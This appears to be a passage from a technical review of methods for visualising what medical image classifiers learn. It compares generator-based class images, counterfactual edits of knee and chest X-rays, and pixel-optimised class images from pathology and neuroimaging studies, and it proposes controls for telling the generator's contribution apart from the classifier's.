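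To find out whether the pictures reflected the classifier or the generator, the researchers kept the generator the same and trained three new classifiers on 2,000 classes each. Half of the classes contained ordinary photographs and half contained altered copies. They cut the copies into quarters and shuffled them for one classifier, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the copies for the third. The images generated for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, wrong colours or washed-out detail, while those for the ordinary classes often looked normal. So a classifier can push this generator well away from ordinary photographs. But these alterations affected whole images, so the experiment doesn't show whether a sign of a few pixels would appear in the generated images.

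Very similar classes were a problem here too. The images for Indian and African elephants were almost indistinguishable. In a preliminary trial, maximising the class probability instead of the class score gave distinct patterns, but the researchers could not yet fully interpret them.

### How a generator can add or hide a feature

A generator can mislead in both directions, as a small example shows. Suppose it produces knee X-rays from two independent numbers, z₁ and z₂, each with variance 1. Joint narrowing equals z₁, and the size of the bony spurs equals 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂. Narrowing and spur size then have a correlation of 0.8, as they might in the patients whose X-rays the generator was trained on. The classifier's score depends only on the narrowing.

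The gradient with respect to the code is (1, 0). Raising z₁ by 1 narrows the joint by 1 and enlarges the spurs by 0.8, so the spurs grow in the class image even though the classifier does not use them. Pixel optimisation would leave the spurs unchanged, because changing them does not raise the score.

Suppose one hospital tapes a metal marker beside each knee, and the score is the narrowing plus five times the marker's visibility. If the generator never learned to draw the marker, the class image is the same as before. A reader sees convincing arthritis and no marker, although the marker affects the score far more than the narrowing does.

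### Searching for words with DEXTER

*DEXTER* searches for a text prompt instead of a code. Its generator, Stable Diffusion, is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by the prompt. In its fullest version, each round of the search goes as follows:

1. The language model BERT fills six gaps in a sentence of the form "a picture of a … with … and …".
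2. Stable Diffusion draws a picture from the completed sentence.
3. The classifier computes the probability of the target class for that picture.
4. The program backpropagates the logarithm of this probability through the picture and the sentence to a list of 768 numbers placed in front of BERT's input. These are the only numbers it changes.

The gradient is very weak by the end of this chain, so the program also tracks which words have worked best on average and steers BERT towards the best word so far. The classifier assigned 75% of the final pictures to the target class with this steering, compared with 12% without it.

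The paper's high image-quality score, 0.94, is the probability the image-text network CLIP gives that a picture matches "Good photo" better than "Bad photo". The GAN-based method of Nguyen and colleagues scored 0.74, lower than one of the older methods with hand-designed regularisers, and DiffExplainer, an earlier diffusion method, scored 0.89. Stable Diffusion would presumably score well even with no classifier attached, so these scores mostly compare the generators.

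A more informative comparison in the paper covers 30 classes. For each class, the researchers generated 100 pictures from each of several prompts and counted how many the classifier assigned to the target class. An earlier analysis had marked the classifier's five main features as incidental to the class in 15 cases and as genuine in the other 15.

| Prompt | Incidental features | Genuine features |
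|---|---|---|
| The class name alone | 43% | 86% |
| A description by ChatGPT | 41% | 79% |
| A caption from DiffExplainer's pictures | 33% | 48% |
| The optimised words | 63% | 88% |

With genuine features, the optimised words did hardly better than the class name alone. A realistic tiger that scores highly for "tiger" is therefore weak evidence about the classifier, since Stable Diffusion could have generated one without any search. With incidental features, the search added 20 points, so the useful evidence is in how the optimised words differ from the class name.

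In a user study, 100 online participants compared generated pictures with heat maps on real photographs. They more often noted similarities of meaning or setting for *DEXTER*, and similarities of shape, colour or texture for DiffExplainer. This fits *DEXTER*'s search method, which can only choose words. In medical grading, a change in texture may matter more than anything those words can name.

### Known biases that DEXTER found, and a report that went further

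The best evidence for the method comes from classifiers with a known shortcut. In the Waterbirds dataset, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. *DEXTER* found the words "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for the land-bird class and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for the water-bird class, none of which names a bird.

The researchers then used CLIP to sort the training photographs by their similarity to these words, and retrained the classifier to do well on every group, including birds against the unusual background. Accuracy on the worst group was 90.5%, up from 62.6% with ordinary training. The best competing method, which needed data to find the groups, reached 92.4%. On CelebA, a dataset of faces in which few of the blond people are men, worst-group accuracy was 91.3%, up from 47.7% with ordinary training. The method needs training images for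 the sorting and retraining, but not for the word search.

*DEXTER* can also write a report on a classifier. It collects 50 pictures that the classifier assigns to a given class, then has ChatGPT caption each one and look for biases in the captions. The paper tests this on classifiers that separate people in their twenties from people in their fifties. One of them was trained on data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one.

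The report on its younger class mentioned an excess of men, but only after possible biases in skin tone and facial features, which the researchers had not planted. Those biases may come from Stable Diffusion, the captions or the classifier. The report on a classifier trained on balanced data found no significant bias. Participants rated the reports 4.0 out of 5 on average, but the researchers had told them beforehand which classifiers were biased, so the ratings don't show that a reader could discover the bias from a report.

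The researchers ran two further checks on the generator's contribution. They first started the search from a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger", and the final pictures scored as well as before. The search can therefore recover from a bad start, but both runs shared Stable Diffusion's own tendencies. For the second check, the researchers took the main visual cue from each of 30 reports and added it to the plain prompt. The classifier assigned an average of 81% of these pictures to the class, up from 65% with the plain prompt alone. The share fell in three classes, most clearly for "rifle", where the cue was people in dark clothing. This check is useful because it tests the reports' claims on the classifier, but it would be stronger with real photographs.

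The method depends on words, which limits its use for severity grades. The program can choose only words that BERT and CLIP both store as single units, which probably rules out "microaneurysm". It also could not easily describe a joint gap that is half a millimetre narrower.

### Matching the features of real images with VITAL

VITAL, a method by Görgün and colleagues, uses no generator. It starts from random pixels and takes its image prior from about 50 real images of the class. For each feature detector in several layers, the program sorts the activations from the new image and from the reference images, then pushes each of the new image's values towards the reference value of the same rank. Suppose a detector gives 3, 1 and 2 at three positions in the new image, and the sorted reference values are 0, 4 and 5. The targets are 5, 0 and 4, and the average squared error is 3.

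This discourages the repeated eyes and beaks common in other class images, because they would produce high values at too many positions. But the comparison ignores where each value occurs. Görgün and colleagues report difficulties with complex spatial arrangements and unrealistic local structure, for example in an image of a Persian cat. The definition of severe retinopathy depends on haemorrhages in each of the four quadrants of the retina, but haemorrhages crowded into one quadrant could produce a similar set of activations.

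VITAL's images are far easier to recognise than those from older methods. CLIP named the correct class for 66.6% of VITAL's images from a ResNet50, compared with 69.1% of real photographs. The figure was 29.9% for DeepInversion, which combines the class score with feature statistics, and 12.9% for MACO. For one vision transformer, CLIP recognised VITAL's images more often than the real photographs (68.2% against 64.8%). VITAL also did well on a standard measure of realism, but that measure compares network features, which is close to what VITAL optimises.

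The 58 people who described class images without knowing the class also rated how well images matched a class name or a set of reference photographs, and VITAL did best on both of these tasks too. In a second study, 42 people took the test with partly covered photographs. For class images, they chose correctly 100% of the time with VITAL and with DeepInversion, 93% with MACO and 90% with the 2017 recipe. For units inside the network, they chose correctly 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the 2017 recipe. The pairs in this study were probably easier than those in the earlier experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, where people who saw synthetic images were correct only about 67% of the time on this kind of task. The new study also covered only four classes and nine units.

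It is harder to tell how much of a VITAL image comes from the classifier. Görgün and colleagues added 5, 10 and then 20 images from other classes to the references. The share of generated images that CLIP recognised fell from 66.6% to 61.0%, 56.2% and 47.3%, although the classifier had not changed. The classifier still assigned more than 99% of the generated images to the intended class, so its predictions did not reveal that some of the references were wrong.

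For the ResNet50, the basic version for classes matches layers that come before the final step, where the network computes its class scores. Its objective does not contain the class score, so the same references would give the same image even if that final step had random weights. A row of VITAL images for five severity grades would therefore show how patients with each grade are represented in the network's features, including any blur or laser scars that these features register, but not which of those features the network uses to assign the grade.

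Görgün and colleagues also tried weighting each activation by its estimated contribution to the class score, which includes the final step again. For "agaric", a type of mushroom, the weighted image emphasised the cap and the colour of its spores and left out the rest of the mushroom. They describe a trade-off between readability and faithfulness to the network. The weighted version is the better choice for checking a grading network, even if its images are harder to read.

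### Moving a knee X-ray towards a higher grade

Generators can also change an existing scan. Schutte, Moindrot and colleagues (2021), in *Using StyleGAN for Visual Interpretability of Deep Learning Models on Medical Images*, did this with 20,123 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative and a classifier trained to assign Kellgren-Lawrence grades. They trained StyleGAN2, a type of GAN that generates each image from a code of 512 numbers, and an encoder network that finds the code for a given image. They then generated many knee images, recorded the classifier's output for each one, and fitted a linear model that predicts this output from the code.

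The weights of the linear model, α, give a direction in the space of codes. For a patient's X-ray with code *w*, the edited picture is

G(w + λα)

where a larger λ should mean more severe arthritis. In the published example, the joint space narrows and bony spurs grow as λ increases. A heat map for the same X-ray marked only the outer side of the joint, without showing what was wrong there. Three radiologists who tried to tell generated knees from real ones were right 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

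The researchers compared the edited pictures with the same patient's real X-rays taken 12, 24 and 72 months later, and judged the simulated progression biologically plausible. This is a better check than most class images get, because it follows one knee over time. But it is a visual comparison of a single case, and the resemblance is evidence about the generator as much as about the classifier. A generator that has learned how arthritic knees look will produce plausible arthritis when an image is edited along almost any direction that correlates with severity. If its training images included this patient's later X-rays, the match would be even weaker evidence about what the classifier has learned.

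Schutte and colleagues also reduced the grades to a yes-or-no label by pooling grades 0 and 1 against grades 2 to 4. The direction α therefore separates knees with arthritis from knees without it, and anything the sequence shows about the steps from 2 to 3 or from 3 to 4 is an extrapolation. Every step follows the same direction in the code, so the method would produce a smooth sequence anyway. The linear model also only approximates the classifier. Its AUC on the pooled task was 0.80, compared with 0.89 for the classifier, so the direction probably misses part of what the classifier uses.

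A direct remedy is to fit a separate direction for each pair of neighbouring grades and run every edited picture through the original classifier. If the classifier's expected grade does not rise along the sequence, the pictures show what the stand-in learned about severity rather than what the classifier learned.

### Heart failure on chest X-rays

A high blood level of BNP, a hormone that the heart releases, is a sign of heart failure, so BNP gives researchers a continuous measure of severity that doesn't depend on human graders. In *Chest Radiographs in Congestive Heart Failure*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2019) trained a GAN on 96,099 chest X-rays without a BNP result, and trained an encoder to compress an X-ray to 100 numbers. They then used 7,390 X-rays with a BNP result to train a small network to predict BNP from those numbers. This network separated normal from raised levels with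 an AUC of 0.82.

To explain a prediction, the program changes the code until the predicted BNP is normal, draws the "healthy" version, and colours the differences on the original X-ray. The researchers call the result a generative visual rationale. They compared these rationales with those from a second network, which they had deliberately overfitted until it memorised its training X-rays. Its AUC on new X-rays was only 0.75. Two readers each judged 50 rationales per network twice, without knowing which network had produced them.

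| Feature highlighted | Correctly trained | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 76.5% | 32% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 23.5% | 8% |
| No sign of heart failure | 20% | 63.5% |

Both sets came from the same generator, so the gap is due to the predicting networks. The overfitted network's 32% is a rough estimate of how often an enlarged heart appears when a network has not properly learned to use it, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 for an enlarged heart in a single rationale. The true ratio may be higher, because even the overfitted network had learned something.

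The readers also noticed, unexpectedly, that the rationales often showed reduced body mass as a reason for high BNP, in 72.5% of readings for the correctly trained network and 16% for the other. The researchers found reports that obesity lowers BNP only after this. In another example, they raised the predicted level for a healthy 91-year-old man, and at 4,000 ng/L something like a pacemaker appeared in the image of his chest. They concluded that the network had learned to treat pacemakers as a sign of high BNP. That may be right, but a generator that has mostly seen pacemakers in patients with large, failing hearts could also add one when raising the prediction required only a larger heart. Comparing the network's predictions for real patients with and without pacemakers, matched for heart size, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

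Seah and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't explain an existing network, because the predictor has to work from the generator's code. This design has the advantage of preventing the predictor from relying on details the encoder discards, but an ordinary classifier that sees the whole X-ray may use them.

Hasenstab, Hahn and colleagues (2024) describe SEE-GAAN, which works with existing networks, in *Simulating clinical features on chest radiographs for medical image exploration*. Their encoder and generator were trained on more than 20,000 chest X-rays. To show how a measurement appears in the images, the program orders X-rays by that measurement, fits a smooth path through the codes the encoder produces for them, and generates images along that path. It blanks out changes no larger than those from randomly shuffled codes.

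The researchers made one such sequence for the measured blood level of a close relative of BNP and another for a network's predictions of that level. In the first, the heart and the lung vessels grew and the chest wall became less dense. In the second, the heart and chest wall changed most, and the vessels changed less. The network may be neglecting a sign of disease if that sign is prominent in the measured sequence but faint in the predicted one, and a single sequence could not reveal this.

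However, both sequences rest on correlations. If a network used only heart size, patients with high predictions would still tend to have enlarged vessels, because the two occur together. To investigate two wrong predictions, Hasenstab and colleagues shifted each patient's code until the network's prediction matched the measured level. For the patient whose level the network had overestimated, the shift made the heart smaller and the chest wall denser. This does test the network's response, but it changes several features at once.

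They also made a sequence from one scanner manufacturer to another, which showed a denser chest wall on one manufacturer's machines. A researcher could make the same kind of sequence for age, scanner and image quality before looking at any grades. If the grade sequence closely resembles the scanner sequence, differences between scanners are an obvious possible cause.

*medXGAN* (Dravid, Schiffers and colleagues, 2022) instead trains the generator with feedback from the classifier. One part of the generator's latent code controls anatomy and the other controls disease, so setting the disease part to zero removes the disease but keeps the same anatomy. The COVID-19 classifier correctly labelled 75.0% of real chest X-rays, but it gave 93.7% of the generated ones the label the generator was aiming for. For brain tumours, the figures were 85.2% and 99.2%. The generated images therefore either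 show clearer cases than the real ones or contain faint patterns that lead this particular classifier to give the intended label. Scores from a separately trained classifier would help to tell which.

### Diffusion methods for neighbouring grades

More recent work replaces the GAN with a diffusion model. Wang, Ru and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Counterfactual Augmentation*, move the code of a real knee X-ray from one Kellgren-Lawrence grade towards the next. Each step combines two directions, plus some random noise:

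step direction = (1 − λ) × realism + λ × grade

The realism direction leads towards codes that are common among real knees. The grade direction is the direction in which log P(new grade) − log P(old grade) rises fastest. For neighbouring grades, that difference equals the adjacent-grade contrast, so the arbitrary part that all the class scores share cancels out.

The program scales both directions to the same length. A classifier that barely separates two grades therefore steers the picture as strongly as one that separates them well, so a visible change is not evidence that the classifier learned the difference. The realism direction may also favour common grades. In the authors' data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, only 235 of 8,833 knees were grade 4. A final clean-up removes remaining noise without using the classifier and could add or erase a small sign, so the classifier needs to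 score the pictures again afterwards.

Wang and colleagues use the edited X-rays mainly as extra training data for borderline cases, and report better accuracy on two large collections. When the method is used to read a grading network, setting the weight λ to zero provides a simple control, because the diffusion model then edits the knee by itself. Any change that appears equally in that run is not due to the classifier.

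Wang and colleagues also describe two related methods. Atad and colleagues edit codes to show the smallest changes that would alter a diagnosis of vertebral fracture or diabetic retinopathy. An earlier model by Wang's group, trained on pairs of X-rays of the same patient, fills in the stages between a healthy knee and a badly worn one. Its pictures can show how arthritis develops, but they are not evidence of what a grading network uses.

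*Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers* (2025) uses one diffusion model as both generator and classifier. The model picks the diagnosis under which it reconstructs the scan with the least error, then draws the scan as it would look with another diagnosis. In one example, a melanoma changes colour and fades. No second network can add signs of its own to the pictures, but they explain only that diffusion model. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) instead computes the change from healthy to diseased using only the classifier. It is not yet known whether clinicians find its pictures useful for checking a network.

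### Separating the generator from the classifier

A generator can mislead by adding features or by leaving them out, and no single control covers both. The first two tests in the table check for added features, and the last two check for omitted ones.

| Control | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Repeat the edit with the same generator and a classifier trained on shuffled labels | The same signs appear |
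| Undo one sign in the edited picture and keep the others | The predicted grade does not change |
| Encode and redraw real images without editing them | The classifier's scores change |
| Train a classifier on images with a planted mark that it comes to rely on | The mark never appears in the class image |

In the knee example with two signs, undoing the spurs would leave the score unchanged, while undoing the narrowing would lower it. That would show that the generator added the spurs. The test works best if the researcher pastes the original spurs back into the picture.

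Redrawing real images would expose the missing marker, because knee images from the hospital that uses it would lose most of their score. It could also expose a classifier's hidden reliance on chest drains, if the redrawn X-rays lacked the tube. Schutte and colleagues found that their method reconstructed knees well but not images of lymph-node tissue, which vary more. They suggest that the generator fails to draw images that are rare in its training data. An unusual implant or a second hospital's equipment would also appear in rare images.

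Pixel optimisation, by contrast, seldom draws a sign that has no effect on the score, but often fails to show one that does. In the earlier example of a recipe that rarely gives readable images, seeing a narrow joint gap still had a likelihood ratio of 5. A generator might draw a narrow gap 95% of the time when the network uses it and 80% of the time when it doesn't, because severe knees usually have one. Seeing the narrow gap would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, and would raise the probability that the network uses it from 50% to 54%, however realistic the knee looks.

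A missing narrow gap would be more informative with the generator. Its ratio is 0.05/0.20, or 0.25, which lowers a probability of 50% to 20%, whereas a missing narrow gap in a noisy pixel image hardly changes the probability. This holds only if the generator can draw a narrow gap. A noisy pixel image is more likely to show a shortcut that the generator can't draw, such as another hospital's text in the corner of the X-ray.

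## What has been found on medical images and medical grades

Few researchers have optimised pixels for a medical classifier without a generator. Three studies made an image for every class, and a fourth made images for units inside its networks. Their classes were tissues, diagnoses, tumour types and sex, not severity grades, but these studies are still the best available guide to how doctors could interpret a row of grade images.

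### Nine tissues and four pathologists

*Class visualizations and activation atlases for computational pathology* (Gustav, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these studies that reports using blinded readers. The team used scans of thin tissue slices stained pink and purple. To build their classifier, they trained only a final layer, using cross-entropy, on top of UNI, a vision transformer that another group had trained on pathology images. The first data set contained 100,000 small squares from 86 slides of bowel cancer, in nine classes: fat, background, debris, lymphocytes (a type of immune cell), mucus, smooth muscle, normal bowel lining, tumour, and stroma (the fibrous tissue around a tumour). The classifier labelled 92% of the test squares correctly.

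The researchers maximised the raw class score from random starts and made several images for each class. Four pathologists viewed these images and real scans in random order. Without knowing the correct answers, they assigned each one a class or marked it as uncertain.

Agreement between the pathologists is measured by Fleiss' κ (kappa), which corrects for chance:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is how often two readers gave an image the same label, averaged over all pairs of readers and all images. E is how often they would have agreed by chance, given how often the group used each label. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

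In a preprint of the study, Gustav and colleagues report a κ of 0.75 for real scans and 0.31 for class images. If the pathologists used all nine labels equally often, they would agree by chance 1/9 of the time, and these values would mean that two pathologists agreed on about 78% of the scans and 39% of the class images.

Even a κ as low as 0.31 is compatible with fairly good recognition. If all images were equally hard and wrong answers fell evenly on the other eight classes, two readers who were each right 61% of the time would agree on 39% of the images, which gives a κ of about 0.31. The preprint describes accuracy on the class images as moderate to high and specificity as high. Specificity is the share of images from other classes that a reader keeps out of a given class. High specificity is less impressive than high accuracy here because, with nine classes, someone who guesses gets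 89%.

The journal version adds a significance test, in which real scans scored better than class images in all 42 comparisons, by between 0.03 and 0.59. The comparisons are not independent, because they combine seven measures, three sets of labels and two ways of treating uncertain answers, all applied to the same four people's labels. The test allows only for chance differences between images, so other pathologists might have done better or worse.

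The pathologists recognised four tissues fairly consistently: fat, lymphocytes, normal bowel lining and tumour. The images for fat showed large empty bubbles with thin walls, those for lymphocytes showed densely packed small nuclei, and those for tumour showed crowded, irregular glands. The images most clearly failed to distinguish stroma from smooth muscle, which the pathologists often confused. Both tissues stain pink and contain long, thin cells.

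### Does the ambiguity come from the tissue or the method?

For a harder test, Gustav and colleagues trained a second final layer to distinguish eleven types of cancer. It labelled 86% of the test images correctly, but the pathologists found its class images much harder to identify. They mistook some lymphoma images for sarcoma, a cancer of connective tissue, and some melanoma images for lymphoma. They still identified melanoma better than most types, as they did adenocarcinomas (cancers of gland-forming tissue) when the researchers counted these as one class.

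The study also illustrates how much knowing the class in advance helps a reader. A figure caption describes the breast cancer images as showing irregular ducts or lobules of tumour cells, but the blinded pathologists repeatedly labelled breast cancer images as a kidney cancer.

In the preprint, Gustav and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity reflects "intrinsic pathological complexity rather than visualization artifacts". Their main evidence comes from activation atlases, another kind of optimised image. To make an atlas, a program records the activations that real images produce in a middle layer of the network, places similar activations close together on a grid and averages them within each cell. It then optimises one image per cell to produce that average activation. The pathologists labelled these images too.

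| Images | κ |
|---|---|
| Real scans, nine tissues | 0.75 |
| Class images, nine tissues | 0.31 |
| Atlas images, nine tissues | 0.58 |
| Atlas images, five cancer types | 0.59 |
| The same, with colon and rectal cancer merged | 0.82 |
| Atlas images, eleven cancer types | 0.11 |
| The same, with all adenocarcinomas merged | 0.37 |

Some of these figures support their view. Merging the labels for colon and rectal cancer raised κ from 0.59 to 0.82. These two cancers look very similar under the microscope, so no method could be expected to give them clearly different images.

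But the tissue can't explain why κ fell from 0.75 to 0.31, because the same pathologists were naming the same nine tissues both times. It also doesn't explain well why they confused stroma with smooth muscle. They had identified smooth muscle clearly on real scans, where the confusion Gustav and colleagues mention is between stroma and mucus. The higher κ for atlas images of the same tissues is further evidence that the method contributed to the fall. Those images were made with the same network and most of the same optimisation settings, but by matching activations from real images instead of pushing a class score as high as possible. The comparison isn't perfect, since the atlas images come from a different layer and each represents a mixture of real images. Still, it suggests that maximising the score accounts for a good part of the fall in κ.

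Agreement on optimised images did fall where experts also agreed less about real images, but both explanations predict this. If the method loses fine detail, readers could still tell fat from lymphocytes but would struggle with cancers that differ only in fine detail, which are also the ones experts find hard on real scans. The journal version is more cautious than the preprint, mentioning only "covariation" between the two kinds of agreement and warning against treating distances in an atlas as measurements. A more direct test would keep the network's weights and change the visualisation method. If stroma and smooth muscle then became easy to tell apart, the first method was at fault.

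A classifier with random weights in its final layer would have been a useful and easy control, because Gustav and colleagues trained only that layer. UNI already represents many kinds of tissue, so maximising a random combination of its features might also produce tissue-like images. The blinded labels reduce this concern for fat and lymphocytes, since a random combination would not regularly produce the right tissue. They reduce it less for the cancer types, which the pathologists often mislabelled.

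Gustav and colleagues adjusted the bowel images to a common colour standard, but not the images of the eleven cancer types. If laboratories stained some of those cancers differently from others, the classifier could have used colour as a shortcut. The researchers list variation in staining among the problems that experts might notice in class images. However, they also warn that the colours in their images may be artefacts of the optimisation, and they interpret the images mainly by texture, cell density and layout. Anyone who reads the images this way will probably miss a shortcut based on colour.

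### A shortcut judged "highly unlikely"

Mohammadi, Cooper and colleagues (2022) used class images to support a much stronger conclusion in *Weakly supervised learning and interpretability for endometrial whole slide image diagnosis*. They trained a network to sort biopsies of the womb lining into malignant, benign and insufficient (too little tissue for a diagnosis). They had about 2,900 slides, each from a different patient, and the only training label for each slide was its overall diagnosis.

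A slide is too large for one pass through a network, so the program cuts it into patches of 256 by 256 pixels. A ResNet50 trained on ordinary photographs turns each patch into 1,024 numbers. A second network weights each patch by importance, takes the weighted average of the patches' numbers, and computes the three class scores from it. The program classified 87.0% of the test slides correctly and found 90.3% of the malignant ones.

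Mohammadi and colleagues made the class images by starting from a patch of zeros and maximising each class score for 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.001. They mention no regulariser or random alterations. A fixed start normally leads to the same result, so repeating the run would not have shown how stable the images were. Each class image is also a slide with only one patch, so it can show what cells look like but not how glands are arranged over a larger area, which matters for the diagnosis.

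The pathologists who advised the researchers found that the patterns in the "malignant" image strongly resembled epithelial cells, with roundish outlines, round nuclei and clear membranes. This cancer starts in the epithelium, the layer of cells that lines the womb and forms its glands. The heat maps, made by covering parts of each patch and measuring how the class scores changed, fit this reading, because epithelium counted towards "malignant" on both malignant and benign slides.

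Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that the network is "highly unlikely" to rely on a spurious correlation, such as the amount of tissue or differences in staining. The images and heat maps support a weaker claim, that something about epithelium raises the "malignant" score. Its presence alone can't separate the two classes, because benign slides contain epithelium too and the network usually classified them correctly. The researchers say only that it "seems possible" that the network learned to recognise an abnormal arrangement of glands. A heat map also can't show whether the network is responding to the shape of the epithelium or to its colour, so a network that relied on how darkly a laboratory stains epithelium could produce the same map.

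The heat maps also match the experts' outlines of malignant tissue less closely than the pixel agreement suggests. On average, across 129 correctly classified malignant slides, the maps and outlines agreed on 89% of pixels, but the maps covered only 52% of the malignant area, and 72% of the marked area was malignant. These averages imply that malignant tissue covered roughly 16% of the pixels, so a blank map would have agreed with the outlines on about 84%.

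The network's design is a better argument against a shortcut based on the amount of tissue. Because the network averages the patches, a slide with twice as many patches of the same kind would get the same scores.

The best evidence on staining comes from the choice of test slides and doesn't depend on the class images. Mohammadi and colleagues kept all slides from two of the eight staining laboratories out of training, and these made up 694 of the 911 test slides. They don't give the accuracy for each laboratory, but the overall accuracy of 87.0% means about 118 errors. Even if all of these were on slides from the two new laboratories, the network would have classified 83% of those slides correctly. Its accuracy on validation slides from laboratories it had trained on was 85.6%, so unfamiliar staining did little harm.

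The held-out laboratories don't rule out other shortcuts. All the tissue came from four hospitals in Glasgow, each of which preserved and processed its own samples, and slides from all four were in both the training and the test set. If one hospital supplied an unusually large share of the cancers, the network could have learned to recognise how that hospital handled tissue and still have done well on the test. Leaving out one hospital at a time would test this, as would a table of diagnoses by hospital.

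### A mixed tumour type that looked intermediate

A class image can look like a midpoint between two others even when the classes have no order. This happened with a mixed type of brain tumour in *Deep learning and transfer learning for brain tumor detection and classification* (Rustom, Moroze and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used cross-entropy to train AlexNet, an older and fairly small image classifier, on MRI scans. The classes were normal brains, astrocytoma, oligodendroglioma and oligoastrocytoma, an outdated name for tumours with a mixture of cells. They trained one network on T1 scans and another on T2 scans, two types of MRI that show tissue with different contrast. They also trained a second version of each network, which had first learned to detect camouflaged animals.

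They made one image per class with a standard software function that starts from random pixels. They described the astrocytoma image as a repeated pattern of nodes and the oligodendroglioma image as more bulbous. The image for the mixed type seemed to have both, with a node in the centre and a bulb around it. Consistent with this, the mixed tumours lay mostly between the other two types on a map of the networks' outputs for real scans.

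Astrocytoma, oligoastrocytoma and oligodendroglioma are types of tumour, not grades, so an oligoastrocytoma is not a stage between the other two. Any class that shares some features with each of two others can look intermediate. The details of the image may help to distinguish such a class from a middle grade. The image for a middle grade should show a moderate amount of a sign, such as joint narrowing, that is weaker in the grade below and stronger in the grade above. The oligoastrocytoma image instead combined two different signs.

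The intermediate look also had little to do with whether the network could recognise the mixed type. The first T1 network identified only 12.5% of mixed tumours, while the version with extra training on animal images identified all of them, though the test set had only about a dozen. Rustom and colleagues found similar patterns in both networks' images, but sharper in the second. Someone who saw only the first image could easily have concluded that the network had learned what a mixed tumour looks like.

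The researchers appear to have interpreted the images themselves, and they knew which tumour was the mixed one. Words like "node" and "bulb" are loose enough that this knowledge could have influenced how they applied them. They could easily have shown people the three tumour images without labels and asked which one combined the other two. Someone guessing would be right a third of the time, so the test would have needed many readers, or many sets of images from separately trained networks.

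The "normal" image had no clear shapes, and Rustom and colleagues infer that the networks use a lack of distinct features as a sign of a normal brain. But all the normal scans came from one hospital system in Boston, while most of the tumour scans came from public archives. The researchers acknowledge that slight formatting differences between sources may have influenced the networks. A network that identified the Boston scans by their brightness or cropping might also produce a "normal" image without any shapes. All four networks classified at least 92% of normal scans correctly, but the image is not evidence that they did so by detecting whether a tumour was present.

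### Planted lesions in brain scans

A visualisation method is hard to judge when nobody knows what the network has learned. In *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data*, Eitel, Melkonyan and Ritter (2022) addressed this by adding a known feature to the images. They added artificial lesions to about half of 136,080 brain scan slices, using discs with soft edges in one version of the data and squares with sharp edges in another. A small network trained on each version could tell slices with and without lesions apart more than 99% of the time.

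They then optimised images for single channels (the responses of one filter across the whole image) in each of the five layers, rather than for class scores. The network trained on squares produced square spots in the second layer and repeated rectangles in the third. The network trained on discs produced round spots and a dense honeycomb. The networks had the same design and were trained on the same kind of slices, so the difference almost certainly comes from the lesions. This is good evidence that pixel optimisation can recover the shape of a simple object that a medical classifier relies on.

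The honeycomb is also a reason for caution about the womb biopsies. A network trained on blurred discs in brain scans produced it, but rounded cells with clear membranes would look like a honeycomb too. Blinded readers might have been unable to tell this pattern from the "malignant" image. If so, that image's resemblance to epithelium is much weaker evidence.

A third network learned to tell male from female brains using whole three-dimensional scans of 1,854 people. It was about 92% accurate, but its images remained blurry, and Eitel and colleagues could not interpret the patterns in its deeper layers. They suggest that it may have needed more training data. Alternatively, the differences between male and female brains may be spread over the whole brain and have no particular shape. The three networks differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show which explanation is right.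 The researchers also propose that data scientists could use such images to check whether a model is suitable for clinical practice. However, their third network would have failed this check even though it worked well on new scans.

If shape makes a feature easy to visualise, some severity grades should be easier to visualise than others. Haemorrhages in the retina are separate objects, somewhat like the planted discs. A narrower joint space is a change in the distance between two bones, which may be more like the diffuse differences between brains. This is a guess, but it is easy to test by planting both kinds of change in X-rays.

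Eitel and colleagues compared several ways to regularise the images. Rotating, shifting or resizing the image left artefacts at its edges. The researchers applied these changes only at every 50th of 256 steps, or five times in all, so the optimisation had little chance to average the artefacts out. Penalising total variation had a gentler effect than a type of bilateral filter, which smoothed the images too strongly. The researchers suspect that low pixel values in the background caused the excessive smoothing. Photographs of the retina also have a large dark background, so a filter that works for ordinary photographs may need new settings there.

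### The missing studies of severity grades

No published study seems to have optimised one image per grade for diabetic retinopathy, knee osteoarthritis or cervical biopsies. For these three, there is therefore no published progression to examine, no record of how doctors read one, and no evidence of how an ordinal loss changes the images in practice. The absence of such studies is less certain for Gleason grades (which describe how abnormal prostate cancer looks), liver fibrosis, breast density and the severity of colitis. The edited knee X-rays made with image generators do show a progression across grades, but they start from real scans and the generator supplies much of their appearance.

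*Deep Synthesis of Realistic Medical Images* (Bart and Hegdé, 2018) comes closest to providing an ordered set of images. Bart and Hegdé fine-tuned a network on about 9,000 sections of mammograms in four categories that run roughly from healthy to cancer: normal, clearly benign, benign after a further examination, and cancer. They then generated new mammograms that experts could not reliably tell from real ones. Their program starts from noise and changes the pixels until pairs of feature detectors respond together as they do for one particular real mammogram. Unlike class visualisation, it does not maximise a class score. A synthetic image of cancer therefore looks like cancer because the original did, whether or not the network uses those features to recognise it. Untrained networks can produce convincing textures in a similar way, so the realism is not evidence of learning either.

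In one exploratory experiment, Gustav and colleagues trained a classifier on tumours and the normal tissue next to them, which is close to an ordered scale. The class images for normal colon showed the pits and mucus-producing cells of a healthy bowel lining, while those for tumours often showed dark, irregular nuclei. Two classes are too few to show whether the network learned anything like a progression, and the researchers did not examine disease stage.

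One reason for the gap may be that researchers who grade images usually want to explain the result for a particular patient. *Deep image mining for diabetic retinopathy screening* (2016) mentions optimised images as a way to find what single units respond to, but describes pixel-level heat maps as more relevant to its task. Heat maps are still the usual choice ten years later, for example in *Diffusion-augmented contrastive learning for diabetic retinopathy severity classification*. *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks*, which used optimised images to study individual filters, reports that they were also rare for networks that outline tumours.

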